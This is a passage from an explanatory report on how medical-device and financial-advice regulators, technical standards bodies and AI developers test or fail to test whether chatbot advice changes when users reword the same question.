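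How much evidence the FDA expects would depend on how strongly the device directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. Advice on whether to seek emergency care for chest pain ranks high, even though it is only information. Innolitics says that adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice less directive. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes this more cautiously, as a point the agency is considering.

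The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, strongly favours this, arguing that monitoring catches failures that no study before launch could predict. That is true of many failures, but reviewing real conversations would not reveal input sensitivity, because the clinician, like the user, sees only one answer to each message. To detect it, the company would also have to repeat its paraphrase tests, especially after changes to the underlying model.

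None of this is binding. The FDA says on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy, and that it doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority for these approaches. The consultation closed on 19 October 2026 after patients, providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* The head of the FDA's digital health centre says the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance only several years later.

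There is little experience with approved products. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, says the FDA cleared a device with a language model, made by UpDoc, in December 2025. They may be counting differently, since Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. That design limits the effect of wording because the recommendation follows fixed rules once the system has recorded the facts. The model could still record a fact wrongly if a patient phrases it unusually.

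### Financial advice

The most detailed rules on automated financial advice date from before chatbots like ChatGPT. They were written for services in which a client fills in a questionnaire and an algorithm turns the answers into a portfolio. If there are ten questions with four options each, there are 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, possible sets of answers. A computer can check them all, but it can't check everything a client might type as free text.

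The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) sets out what it expects of licensed digital advice providers in Regulatory Guide 255, *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016). They should keep a documented test strategy with test cases and results, test algorithms before launch and regularly afterwards, and suspend the advice if they find an error. They should also be able to reconstruct changes to an algorithm over seven years. A company whose chatbot relies on another developer's model might struggle to trace those changes if the developer updates the model without changing its name.

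The guide doesn't mention reworded messages, and it doesn't require licensees to give clients the test results. ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) reviewed newer uses of AI at 23 licensees. Nearly half had no policies that considered consumer fairness or bias, and even fewer had policies on telling consumers about AI.

In the US, *Robo-Advisers*, a 2017 guidance document from Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff, suggests that registered advisers using algorithms check whether their questionnaires collect enough information, ask clear questions and catch inconsistent answers, for example by alerting the client. It also recommends testing the algorithm's code and monitoring its performance. The guidance addresses omissions and contradictions, but not clients who give the same facts in different words.

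The SEC guidance comes closest to requiring disclosure to the end user. It says advisers should explain to clients how the algorithm works, what it assumes and what its limitations are. If an adviser knows that tone changes its chatbot's recommendations, that is plausibly a limitation it should disclose. But this is staff guidance, not a rule, and a general statement about limitations would not tell clients whether their own advice was affected.

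More recent SEC statements don't address whether advice stays the same when a question is reworded. In its 2026 examination priorities, published in November 2025, the SEC's examinations division said it would look at whether automated tools produce advice consistent with investors' profiles, which is a check on individual recommendations. Earlier in 2025, the SEC had withdrawn a proposed rule on predictive technology, but that rule concerned conflicts of interest.

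The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it did not plan to add rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. Under its Consumer Duty, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and check whether they do. If a firm's chatbot gave worse advice to people who write informally, the firm could breach this duty, even though no FCA rule mentions rewording. Firms must also give customers information they can understand, but they have no specific duty to tell them that small changes to their input can change the advice.

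A newer UK regime may indirectly reduce the problem. Since April 2026, authorised firms have been able to offer "targeted support", in which they define groups of customers with shared characteristics and prepare a suggestion for each group. Everyone in a group should then get the same suggestion. But if a language model assigns customers to groups, the wording of a customer's message could still put them in the wrong one.

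All these rules apply to firms in regulated financial services. It is unclear when a general chatbot that suggests a share allocation falls under them, and this depends on national definitions of advice. The 952 people whose messages the economists sent to GPT-5.2 might therefore not have had the protections that clients of a registered robo-adviser have.

### Technical standards

A standard can turn a vague duty to be robust into a specific test, but the published ones stop short of requiring tests of rewording. ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, has an overview from 2021 that describes statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. One such property is stability. In a simple form, it requires that

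f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ε limits how far the changed input *x′* may be from the original *x*. This is the invariance condition applied to a neighbourhood of inputs.

For an image, ε can be the largest permitted change in the brightness of a pixel. For text, the tester first has to decide which messages count as close, for example by listing permitted synonyms. If 20 words in a message each have two acceptable synonyms, the message has 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, versions. A formal proof would cover all of them, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample. But current proof methods work best on networks far smaller than the models behind popular chatbots, so testing a sample is the realistic option for most advisory systems.

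ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), a guide to testing AI-based systems, describes a more suitable method called metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. Invariance and directional tests are examples. The document is a technical report that offers guidance, so a company can leave paraphrases out of its tests without violating it.

European standards could have more legal weight, because if a provider follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. At the Commission's request, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards for the AI Act, including one on robustness. The Commission asked for specifications that consider relevant sources of errors, faults and inconsistencies. This repeats the language of Article 15 and leaves the drafters to decide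 whether to include rewording. If they don't, a provider could comply with the standard without testing paraphrases.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. In its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST treats robustness as the ability to maintain performance under varied circumstances, and asks organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists prompt sensitivity as one reason benchmark results may differ from real-world performance. NIST does not specify how to measure that sensitivity or how much is acceptable.

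### What developers publish

Developers publish tests in which they vary the input, but these mostly measure something other than changed advice. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. It measures reliability by generating several replies to the same conversation, keeping the worst score, and averaging these worst scores over all conversations. This reveals problems that an ordinary average hides. If 5% of replies to a question were seriously flawed, at least one of 16 independent replies would be seriously flawed 56% of the time. But every reply answers an identical message, so the test measures variation between runs, not the effect of wording.

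In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI compared ChatGPT's replies to the same requests after changing an irrelevant detail, the user's name, to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. OpenAI reported no difference in overall quality, and that fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. The recommended savings rate or level of care could change without reflecting a stereotype, so this figure does not measure how often the advice changes.

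Developers have tested the effects of phrasing most directly in politics. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its models on about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from neutral to emotionally charged. The models stayed close to neutral on the calmer prompts and showed moderate bias on the charged ones. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares replies to paired requests from opposing political positions. The same approach would work for comparing replies to calm and frightened descriptions of the same chest pain.

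No major developer appears to publish how often its models' medical, legal or financial advice changes when a request is reworded, and the laws that require safety reports from developers do not require this figure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish information about their most advanced models, but its risk assessments concern catastrophic harm. A developer can therefore comply without reporting whether a typing error changes its chatbot's advice to go to hospital.
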